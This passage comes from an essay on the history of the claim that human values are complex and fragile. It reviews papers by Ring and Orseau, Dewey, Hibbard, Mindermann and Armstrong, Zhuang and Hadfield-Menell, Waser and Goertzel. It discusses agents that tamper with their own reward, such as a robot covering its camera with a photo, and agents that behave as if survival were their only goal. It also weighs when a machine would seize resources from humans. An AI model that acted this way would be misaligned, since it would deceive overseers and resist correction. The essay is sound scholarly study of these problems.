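Only the fourth agent behaves as intended. It seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many theories of its world as it can, and it avoids constant use of the box because a box it has programmed itself teaches it nothing. This agent would serve humanity poorly, since people would interest it only as a source of surprises. But its goal fits on one line, as the other agents' goals do, so it shows that an agent can resist this kind of self-deception without a complicated goal.

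Ring and Orseau also let the world rewrite the agent's program. They argued that, in a simplified case, the ideal reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. It can get perfect rewards as long as it can program the box, so the only remaining threat is a change to its code. They called these results "statements" and "arguments", and reserved "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work.

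Dewey's second agent escapes the box only if the programmer has written a utility function, U, that recognises tampering in every form it might take. The goal-seeker goes wrong because its utility depends only on what it observes. Dewey's U also covers the agent's actions, so the history includes the tampering, and a well-designed U would assign no value to what came afterwards.

Bill Hibbard proposed a more systematic remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent first uses its history to build a model of its environment, then calculates utility from the model instead of from its observations. Suppose a cleaning robot tapes a photograph of a spotless room over its camera. An agent that calculates utility from its observations would assign this a high utility. Hibbard's agent would have a model containing both the dirty room and the photograph, so the dirty room would still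 lower its utility.

The drawback of this remedy is that designers have to state the goal before the agent has built its model, so they must describe rooms and dirt well enough for the agent to find them in whatever model it learns. Hibbard accepted that such descriptions build in assumptions about the world, and that his method would not work in every possible environment. Designers who wanted the agent to care about friendship would also have to describe friendship well enough for the agent to find it in its model.

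In another paper, for the 2012 AGI conference, Hibbard traced this work from Hutter's theory, through Schmidhuber's analysis of agents that can rewrite their own code, to Dewey's paper and two by Orseau and Ring at AGI-11. All of this work concerns how an agent can hold or learn a goal, not how complex the goal is. Any of these equations would still work if U were the number of paperclips. Muehlhauser and Helm cited Dewey, Ring and Orseau, and Hibbard in a footnote explaining what kind of goal system they meant. That is a fair use of the papers, but they would not have supported the chapter's claims about human values.

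### Oesterheld's formula

Some years later, Caspar Oesterheld wrote down a whole ethical theory in mathematical form. Preference utilitarians think that the best outcome is the one in which beings get as much as possible of what they want. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2016) applies this to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to a fixed rule. A formula for such a world has to specify what it means for a pattern of cells to want something. Oesterheld used Bayes' rule:

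P(u | s) ∝ P(s | u) × P(u)

Here s is a structure in the grid, u is a possible utility function, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(s | u) is how likely the structure would be if it existed to serve u, and P(u) is how plausible u was to begin with. P(u | s) is how likely it is that the structure wants what u describes. A history of the world is then better the more it satisfies what the structures in it probably want.

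The formula is a good counterexample to the idea that any theory covering everything people want must be too complex to formalise. It is short because it defines wanting instead of listing wants, and it leaves the details to whatever beings exist, much as coherent extrapolated volition does.

The formula doesn't refute the narrower claim that LessWrong's contributors ended up with, that no short specification would work if people also had to be able to find, trust and run it. Oesterheld presented his work as a first step, not as something anyone could apply immediately. A precise goal can still be unsafe. A powerful machine that maximised total preference satisfaction might fill the world with tiny beings that are very easy to please, the sort of future Muehlhauser and Helm warned about.

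### What behaviour leaves open

To use Oesterheld's formula, someone must choose P(s | u), a theory of how wants appear in the physical world. A 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, shows how much depends on that choice. They asked whether a machine could work out what a person wants from the person's behavior, without assuming that people are rational.

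One mathematical model splits a person into two parts. A reward function, R, describes what the person wants. A planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, biases and weakness of will. The machine sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. To make this as easy as possible, the model assumes the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could not help.

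Take someone who drinks coffee every evening and regrets it at 2 a.m. A friend would say that she wants to sleep but finds coffee hard to resist. Other explanations fit everything she does equally well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and she is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option.

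Any reward function fits a person's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. A machine that cannot rule out any reward function also has no good fallback. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its loss, compared with the best it could have done, is at least half the largest possible loss.

The paper's surprising result is that the usual response, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure that LessWrong's contributors apply to human values. A program that describes any successful explanation can generate the behaviour in one more step, by applying the planner to the reward. A few short operations then turn that behaviour into each of the three absurd explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation.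 The friend's explanation also has to describe which of her acts are lapses, so it is probably longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives another explanation of similar length, in which she has exactly the opposite values.

Mindermann and Armstrong at first called their main claims semi-formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the friend's explanation could be a single character. They assumed a "reasonable" language and admitted that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. Every statement about the complexity of human values needs the same qualification, since a contrived language could also have a one-character command for whatever people care about.

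The absurd explanations raise a doubt about the complexity claim itself. The first makes her values as simple as possible and puts all the complexity in the planner, while the second makes the planner a trivial rule and her values as complicated as everything she does. Both produce the same behaviour, so even a complete record of what people do would not show whether their values are complex unless someone first decided how much of it to attribute to bad planning. People who disagree about whether human values are complex may be making different decisions about this.

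Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that designers have to build in normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and no observation could supply them. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Muehlhauser and Helm's plan to find a hidden utility function also requires a normative assumption, because brain scans could not show that the model-based system is the one that reflects what the person wants.

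### Goals that leave something out

The closest thing to the theorem missing from the 2011 paper appeared nine years later. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), analysed a machine whose goal includes some of the things a person values and omits the rest. They assumed that:

- a list of numbers, called attributes, describes the world, and the person always prefers more of each
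- the machine's goal rises with some attributes and does not include the others
- resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them up
- each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.

If the machine improves its score until no further improvement is possible, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the machine moves any resources supporting it to attributes that count toward the score.

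How much a person loses when a machine ignores one of their values depends on their utility function. Suppose someone has ten units of resources to divide between comfort and friendship, and a machine that values only comfort reduces friendship to its minimum of 0.1. If the person's utility is the sum of the two, it stays at 10. If it is the product, the best division gives 5 × 5 = 25, but the machine's gives 9.9 × 0.1 = 0.99, about 4 percent of the best. A lower minimum would make the result even worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the exact condition under which the loss grows without limit as the minimum falls. The condition is roughly that no gain the available resources allow in other attributes can make up for an unlimited loss in one.

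This theorem makes Yudkowsky's claim about incomplete goals precise and shows that it holds under stated conditions. It needs only two attributes, so it is about fragility rather than complexity. Some of the conditions are demanding. Every attribute must compete for resources, but in practice some good things are by-products of others. For example, a machine might need to leave people their friends in order to make them comfortable. The machine must also go on optimising indefinitely.

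Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then relaxed the assumptions and found that the person does better if the machine leaves everything outside its goal unchanged, or if the person can revise the goal while the machine is working. They concluded that people should treat writing a goal as a continuing process, which the Golem Genie scenario excludes by design.

A more recent theorem directly involves the number of values. In 2025, Aran Nayebi studied how much people and machines must communicate to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. Nayebi proved that with enough objectives or participants, no amount of computing power or rationality removes the need for this communication, and concluded that trying to encode all human values is intractable. The number of objectives is an input to the theorem, so the result does not establish whether people have eighteen values or a million.

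### Value as a product

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), provides a scale that the earlier texts lacked. It defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A near-best future has at least 90 percent of that value, and a mostly-great future at least half. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely people would be to reach a near-best future without aiming for one. They compare such a future to an island that sailors might or might not run into, depending partly on its size.

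They think the island is small partly because the value of a future may be the product of several factors. If there are five factors, each at half its maximum, the future has 0.5<sup>5</sup> of its possible value, or about 3 percent. This gives Yudkowsky's remark about a 90 percent accurate utility function a definite meaning. If value is the product of ten factors and a machine gets each of them 90 percent right, the resulting future is worth about 35 percent of the best possible one.

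Because this model multiplies its factors, chance would rarely produce a good result. If each of five factors were a random number between zero and one, with every number equally likely, fewer than one future in a thousand would be mostly great. If a future's value were the average of the factors instead of their product, half of all futures would be mostly great. The random numbers are the same in both cases, so the conclusion comes almost entirely from the decision to multiply.

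MacAskill uses fragility for a purpose Yudkowsky did not have in mind. He suggests that humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but that a future in which it survives would probably have less than 10 percent of the best feasible value. If those figures were exact, removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 percent of that value, while perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 percent. On this view, people might avoid every catastrophe and build what looks to them like utopia, yet still lose most of the possible value.

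The product model needs a single number for the value of a future, despite Eckersley's objections to such numbers. Its result also depends on how many factors value is divided into. Suppose a future scores 100 percent on every factor except freedom, which scores 50 percent. It keeps 50 percent of its possible value. If someone divides freedom into political and personal freedom and scores each at 50 percent, the same future keeps only 25 percent. Nobody can use this model to say how fragile value is without first settling how many separate goods there are.

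## How reviewers, AGI researchers and machine ethicists responded

The AGI researchers who answered Yudkowsky in print seldom disputed that human values are complicated, but they disagreed with him about what follows from that. Several thought that a machine could behave well without containing a detailed copy of those values. The first academic readers to judge the argument were the anonymous reviewers for the AGI-11 conference.

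### What the programme committee decided

Authors had until 1 March 2011 to submit papers, and the organisers sent out decisions in late April. In their preface, Schmidhuber and colleagues report accepting about half of the 103 submissions, 28 as full papers and 26 as short ones. The printed contents list 27 full papers and 24 short ones, so a few authors presumably dropped out. Yudkowsky's paper was one of the short ones.

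Under the call for papers for AGI-11, the programme committee chose which papers would be talks and which would be posters, based partly on reviewers' opinions of their quality and partly on how far they addressed a topic of core interest to the AGI community. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists Yudkowsky among 22 posters, which participants could view for an hour and a half on the Friday evening. Every long paper got a talk, but only two short papers did, both in a session on neuroscience. The decision to class a paper as long or short therefore largely determined whether it became a talk or a poster.

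There was no shame in presenting a poster at the conference. Daniel Dewey's paper on value learning was a poster, as were two papers by Bill Hibbard and two that Ben Goertzel, a member of the steering committee, wrote or co-wrote. Schmidhuber, who chaired the programme, also had one.

The placing suggests that the committee considered Yudkowsky's paper worth printing but either weaker than the long papers or less central to the field. AGI-11 did not publish its reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer agreed that human values are complex. The committee included people who could have judged the question. Wendell Wallach had co-written a well-known book on machine ethics, and Rafal Rzepka had worked on machines that learn ethics from cases.

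There is some evidence that the subject was a poor fit. Of the 27 long papers, only the one about ethics, by Mark Waser, had its talk outside the main sessions. The organisers put it in a Thursday workshop on the ethics of advanced AGI, before the main programme began. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute also spoke there, so the institute did get to present its concerns. But Waser's paper covered much the same subject as Yudkowsky's and still got ten pages, so poor fit cannot be the whole explanation.

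### How the abstract changed

The committee accepted Yudkowsky's paper under the title of the longer version, and he then published a six-page version under a milder title. The two abstracts have almost nothing in common except the opening statement of the Friendly AI problem and a complaint about people who reject the problem because they think "constraining" our creations is undesirable or unnecessary.

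| | Longer version | Printed version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* | *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* |
| What newcomers wrongly propose | A single moral value | A simple design |
| What Yudkowsky offers | A case that the phrase "positive outcome" hides considerable complexity | A brief account of some reasons to think the problem solvable, but not simply |
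| Why people overlook the difficulty | They search only the good options and imagine a ghost in the machine | Nothing on this |
| Conclusion | Without inheritance from human values, the future will be worthless | A wise strategy would be to learn human values in detail and build on them |

The biggest change is in the last row, where Yudkowsky's prediction in the longer abstract becomes advice in the printed one. The prediction rules out other strategies, but a reader could take the advice and still believe that several others would work just as well. The printed abstract also adds the word "solvable", which makes it more hopeful.

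Yudkowsky aimed the longer abstract at AGI researchers who consider their values cosmopolitan and not tied to the exact form of humanity, writing that the future would be worthless even to them. Many people at the conference would have recognised themselves in this description. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* has only half a sentence on this, near the end, where he says he does not want to bind all future minds to humanity's present form.

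These changes were probably made because the paper had to be shortened, not because a sceptical reviewer demanded them. Shortening seems to have been routine for papers in this category. Eray Özkural's short paper also appeared under a different title from the one the committee had accepted, and Leo Pape and Arthur Kok's short paper refers readers to a longer version online. With six pages, Yudkowsky no longer had room to defend the stronger claims, so a more modest abstract described the contents more accurately. He had not withdrawn anything, and the conference's own list of posters linked to the longer version.

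### Waser's alternative

Waser's *Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than "Friendly AI"* attacks Yudkowsky's older documents, above all the 2004 proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and does not discuss the new conference paper. Waser's tone is harsh, and he compares Friendly AI researchers to a novice climber hugging the cliff, too frightened to step back and look at the options.

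Waser objected that CEV would require a young machine to work out its own goal while it was still short of computing power. If it started far from the right answer, it might do terrible damage before getting there. He also doubted that people's extrapolated wishes would agree, because evolution makes creatures diverge to fill different niches at least as readily as it makes them converge. He quoted Yudkowsky's admission that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. This was a fair criticism, and Yudkowsky later accepted a related objection about a small group that wants to create a hell.

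In another objection, Waser imagines a disaster in which the machine notices that human wants grew out of feeling safe, feeling good and reproducing. It decides that these are what we really want, so it locks our bodies away safely, stimulates our pleasure centres without end and clones us when we wear out. This is a disaster only if safety, pleasure and reproduction leave out most of what people care about, so Waser was relying on the complexity of value, whether or not he would have put it that way.

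In place of CEV, Waser proposed a machine whose top-level goal is to live cooperatively with others. He borrowed from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued for defining moral systems by what they do rather than what they contain. On Haidt's account, they suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible. Waser would give moral standing to anything that has goals and can learn to pursue them better, partly because it might fight back. Such an entity could put its own survival first but could not use anyone without their informed consent. Waser thought even force was better than manipulation, because force is at least out in the open. Others could overrule someone's choices only when the choices were selfish and hurt the community, or when the person was too immature or irrational to choose and a later, rational self would agree.

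If this worked, nobody would have to write down human values or extrapolate them. People would keep their own values, including all eighteen of Frankena's groups, and the machine would only have to avoid violating them. Waser also wanted cooperation to be a limit on the machine's behaviour, or a goal it could finish satisfying, so that it would be free to pursue other things. This avoids telling the machine to pursue a goal "as much as possible", which caused most of the trouble in Muehlhauser and Helm's examples.

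Waser's argument is weakest on why a machine would cooperate. Waser's main answer was that cooperation benefits even the selfish. Suppose a machine gains 3 points a year by cooperating with people, and each year's points are worth 90 percent as much to it as the previous year's. Cooperating forever is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Seizing everything would bring 10 points in the first year. If people could then retaliate and hold the machine to 1 point a year, seizing would be worth 10 + 9 = 19 points, so the machine would cooperate. If they were too weak to retaliate, and the machine could make 5 points a year from what it took, seizing would be worth 10 + 45 = 55 points, so an equally rational machine would seize everything.

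Fox and Shulman had made this objection the year before, and Waser had two replies. He wrote that humans have paid less attention to differences in power as they have become more able to be moral. That may be so, but humans started with the feelings of a social animal. He also pointed out that no machine can be sure of staying the strongest. A more powerful being, possibly one of the machine's own offspring, might turn up and punish it for abusing its power. In the example above, seizing would become the worse choice only if such a being had a better than 11 percent chance of arriving each year and would leave the machine with nothing. Even then, the threat would give the machine no reason to be kind to humans unless the stronger being cared how it had treated them.

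Waser's own example of a very unequal conflict is humans against rainforests. He is right that this conflict wastes resources and destroys capabilities, but people have cleared a great deal of rainforest anyway.

Designers could instead make the machine value cooperation for its own sake, which Waser thought would be easy. They would then have to define selfishness, consent and irrationality for it, which is the kind of work he had hoped to avoid. His rule about irrational people is the hardest to define, because the machine would have to work out what a rational later version of someone would say, which again requires value extrapolation, though for one person at a time. His scheme also gives full rights only to those who accept its principles and subjects the rest to what he called a "stupidity tax", although he claimed that it defends everyone without distinction.

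The proposal still has some merit. A machine that respected a rough idea of consent would probably do far less harm than one that maximised a rough idea of happiness, so a limit on behaviour may need less detail than a goal does. Waser agreed that a machine with a single final goal, such as making paperclips, would be dangerous if someone had the skill to build it and was foolish enough to want it. He therefore disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about what sort of machine people would build.

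### Nine ways to improve the odds

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were then building an AGI through an open-source project called OpenCog, replied at the same ethics workshop as Waser. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published their reply in February 2012.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, granted the complexity claim almost in passing. They thought there were reasonably strong arguments that human values are too complex and many-sided for any compact set of logical rules to capture, and they credited Wallach and his co-author Colin Allen with making the point eloquently. They knew Yudkowsky's work well but cited it on other matters, so the claim had evidently reached AGI researchers through more than one source.

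Goertzel and Pitt also thought that nobody would ever prove an AGI friendly. A proof would need big advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness, which moral philosophers have not managed to supply. If the proof depended on the machine's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, although physicists do not yet have a complete and consistent theory. Goertzel and Pitt therefore tried only to make a good outcome more likely.

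The first two of Goertzel and Pitt's nine suggestions treat values as something to teach. They matched an ethical ability to each of six kinds of memory that psychologists distinguish. Episodic memory lets a mind compare a situation with similar ones it has met before. Sensorimotor memory lets it feel something of what another person feels, and procedural memory gives it good habits that it may be unable to explain. Declarative memory supports explicit moral reasoning. The other two kinds help the mind notice when an ethical question arises and keep its goals in order. They thought an ethically mature mind needed all six, in balance.

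Goertzel and Pitt thought that ethical teaching should match an AGI's stage of development. An AGI would need to learn to share, for example, before it could benefit from a lecture on the nature of justice. They planned to let human players teach OpenCog's characters inside a game world, where the characters could also watch how people treated one another. At first, the AGI's goals would lean towards winning its teacher's approval.

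This is a sensible answer to complexity, since children learn values that nobody could write down. But children are born with much already built in, and Goertzel and Pitt stressed how much human empathy depends on infancy and the body. Teaching by approval also faces the objection Yudkowsky had raised against Hibbard, that a machine seeking signs of approval may find other ways to produce them.

OpenCog's developers wanted an AGI to have clearer goals than people have, with a few stable ones at the top and the rest derived from them. They did not want to copy human motivation, partly because people with unchecked power often abuse it. In the systems they had built, the goals included maintaining an energy supply, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. They acknowledged that they had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness, so OpenCog offered no experimental evidence either way in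 2012.

Goertzel and Pitt also suggested that self-improvement go slowly at first, with people closely involved, and that a society of AGIs with similar ethics monitor its members. They admitted that such a society would be helpless if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the others and its ethics changed in the process. Their last suggestion was to build advanced AGI before better technology allowed people with little interest in ethics to build it by brute force.

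They thought it impossible to estimate how much any of this would help. As an illustration, if each of the nine measures independently cut the risk of disaster by a tenth, about 39 percent of the risk (0.9<sup>9</sup>) would remain. That would be a real achievement, but the remaining risk would make it uncomfortable to go faster.

The deeper disagreement with Yudkowsky was about fragility. A machine that learned human ethics from teachers and games would get it roughly right. Improving the odds bit by bit is a reasonable plan if roughly right values usually lead to a roughly good future, or to one that people can go on correcting. But if one missing value can ruin everything, a well-taught machine might not be much safer than a badly taught one. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that value is complex, but their plan makes sense only if it is not very fragile. They did not argue for that assumption,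 and Yudkowsky had supported his view that value is fragile with little more than examples.

### Aggregating values instead of extrapolating them

In 2010 Goertzel had proposed his own replacement for CEV, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), which leaves out most of the extrapolation. The machine looks for a set of values that is reasonably compact, coherent and consistent, and close to the values that humanity collectively holds now.

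Goertzel and Pitt explained the difference using the example of Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be a nonviolent person. CEV would ignore his desire to kill because he wants to be rid of it. CAV would ignore it because hardly anyone shares it and because it fits badly into a compact, consistent model of what people value.

The two methods agree here only because the desire is rare. If most people wanted to kill Martians, CAV would have much less reason to leave that desire out, but CEV still might if people would be ashamed of it on reflection. CAV could also make the opposite mistake and leave out a good value because few people hold it. Suppose adding a value to the model gains one point for each person who holds it and loses ten points for making the model longer. In a village of 100, a wish shared by 60 people would be included and one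 shared by three would be left out, even if the village kept slaves and those three wanted to abolish slavery.

The demand for compactness is awkward for anyone who thinks human values are complex. Goertzel asked only for a reasonably compact list, but whatever the benefits of compactness, it requires the machine to drop something people care about, and Yudkowsky's warning was about dropped values. The proposal is safe to the extent that we can do without the values it drops, and how widely a value is held is a poor guide to whether we can do without it.

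By 2012 Goertzel preferred the name coherent blended volition (CBV), because people kept taking the older name to mean an average. A blend, in the sense he and Pitt borrowed from cognitive science, keeps the most essential parts of several views and makes something new and harmonious out of them. The people involved have to agree that it includes enough of their own view. For a vegetarian and a steak lover, a good blend might be a meal they both enjoy, rather than half a steak each.

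Goertzel and Pitt thought people should do the blending. They pointed to a method that had helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which opponents worked through detailed scenarios of the future together, and they hoped Internet technology could support something similar on a global scale. Letting people do the extrapolating seemed better to them than programming CEV, which they thought would involve many subtle judgement calls however it was done. They also saw no strong reason to expect extrapolated wishes to converge, and thought that even if they did, the result might not reflect human needs in any way people could understand.

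The main advantage of Goertzel and Pitt's plan is that people can see the blend of values it produces and object before any machine acts on it. With CEV they would mostly have to trust the procedure. The plan has practical problems, several of which Goertzel and Pitt raised themselves. The Internet encourages people to talk in short messages to those who already agree with them, and search engines show them what they find comfortable. Some conflicts may also be impossible to blend, if each side's essential demand is that the other give way.

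They also suggested that an AGI could moderate the discussions by summarising people's views and pointing out conflicts. This creates a less obvious problem, because the AGI would help shape the values it was about to receive. Dewey's value learner had the same problem with leading questions.

John Gray Cox, of the College of the Atlantic in Maine, later took up both the aim and much of the title. Cox argued in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (2015) that mainstream ethical theories are badly suited to making an AGI friendly because they are monological, meaning that one reasoner could in principle work out the answer alone. This is close to the idea behind CBV, that people have to find shared values by talking to each other.

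### The chapter's readers

Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter received more visible scrutiny before publication than Yudkowsky's paper did. Readers could comment on the draft on LessWrong, and one wanted more about solutions. The published chapter spends only about four pages near the end on the proposal to extrapolate values, including the list of open questions.

Muehlhauser and Helm thanked anonymous reviewers and eight named people in their acknowledgements. Several of the eight were close to the institute. Salamon worked there, Joshua Fox had written a paper with Shulman, and Dewey had thanked Yudkowsky and Salamon for help with his own paper. Such readers are good at finding gaps in an argument but less likely to reject its starting point. They also missed the errors in the chapter's account of the swapped photographs.

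The book's editors printed an outside reply from the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú, who had worked on artificial emotions. The most useful criticism, however, was unsolicited. John Danaher set out the chapter's argument in numbered steps a year later, and Richard Loosemore attacked its idea of a machine that understands its makers but ignores them.

### Machine ethics

Muehlhauser and Helm borrowed a good deal from machine ethicists. They quoted Michael and Susan Anderson's warning that there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine. They cited Anthony Beavers's observation that two thousand years of moral inquiry have produced no consensus on how to tell right from wrong. They also quoted James Moor, who co-edited the book their chapter appeared in, as saying that more powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics.

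Machine ethicists had less use for what the institute offered in return, and the Andersons' work shows why. In MedEthEx, their program for dilemmas in health care, a person first rates, from −2 to 2, how far each option satisfies or violates a few duties, such as respecting a patient's choices and preventing harm. The program then learns from ethicists' verdicts how to weigh the duties. One rule it found was that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient would suffer harm or lose a great deal of benefit.

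The rule is short and seems sensible within its domain. It does not refute the complexity claim, because whoever enters the ratings has already recognised harm and autonomy in a messy human situation, which is the part Yudkowsky thought nobody could program. The complexity claim is also not much of an objection to MedEthEx, which doesn't need a full account of human values as long as a person does the recognising and can ignore its advice.

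Machine ethics included some work on powerful machines. The Andersons' 2011 anthology has a chapter by J. Storrs Hall on ethics for machines that improve themselves, though Hall was among the optimists Muehlhauser and Helm criticised.

Working independently, Wallach and Allen came closest to the institute's position. Their book *Moral Machines* was published in 2009, two years before Yudkowsky's conference paper. They distinguished top-down approaches, in which programmers supply a moral theory, from bottom-up ones, in which a machine learns morality through experience, and argued that machines would need both. Muehlhauser and Helm organised part of their chapter around this distinction, but rejected both the top-down theories they tried and bottom-up learning. Wallach and Allen thought a combination could work for the machines they had in mind. The two pairs agreed about ethics and differed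 mainly over how powerful the machine would be and whether anyone could repair it after a mistake.

In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, treated Friendly AI as one approach within machine ethics. He concluded that no machine ethics approach could guarantee ethical behaviour from an advanced machine working across many domains, and that some might introduce new risks. He thought machine ethics could still guide some systems in some settings, and that some form of it might be necessary, but that society would also need other technical and social safeguards.

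Brundage's conclusion challenges Yudkowsky, who accepted that values are hard to specify but still relied mainly on specifying them. If Brundage was right, the difficulty is a reason to rely less on any machine's values and more on external safeguards. Yudkowsky would have answered that no safeguards could contain a superintelligence for long, but that is a claim about a superintelligence's power, and the complexity of human values is not evidence for it.

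Philosophers have also argued that complexity offers some protection. On this view, if a goal as complicated as ours can't be written down, a machine has to learn it by weighing conflicting evidence about what to want, noticing where its aims clash and reconciling them. People do something like this when they reason about ethics, and a machine that was good at it might go on to consider other people's aims too.

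The argument has some force against the picture of a brilliant machine that never examines its purpose. But aims can be perfectly consistent and still cruel, and the values a value learner arrives at depend on its evidence and its rules for interpreting that evidence. The argument also gives no reason to think a machine would be safe if its makers gave it a short goal directly, which was the kind of machine Yudkowsky was warning about.

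### Later citations

By late April 2024, Springer had counted 21 citations and 3,065 accesses for *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, which was published in 2011. The count understates the paper's reach because it excludes the longer version. Even so, 21 citations is few for a claim that so many people in AI safety came to take for granted, though most of them probably encountered it in blog posts.

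*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) still cites both texts in support of the complexity claim. The citation shows that the claim has become respectable but adds no evidence for it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats the claim as still open to dispute.
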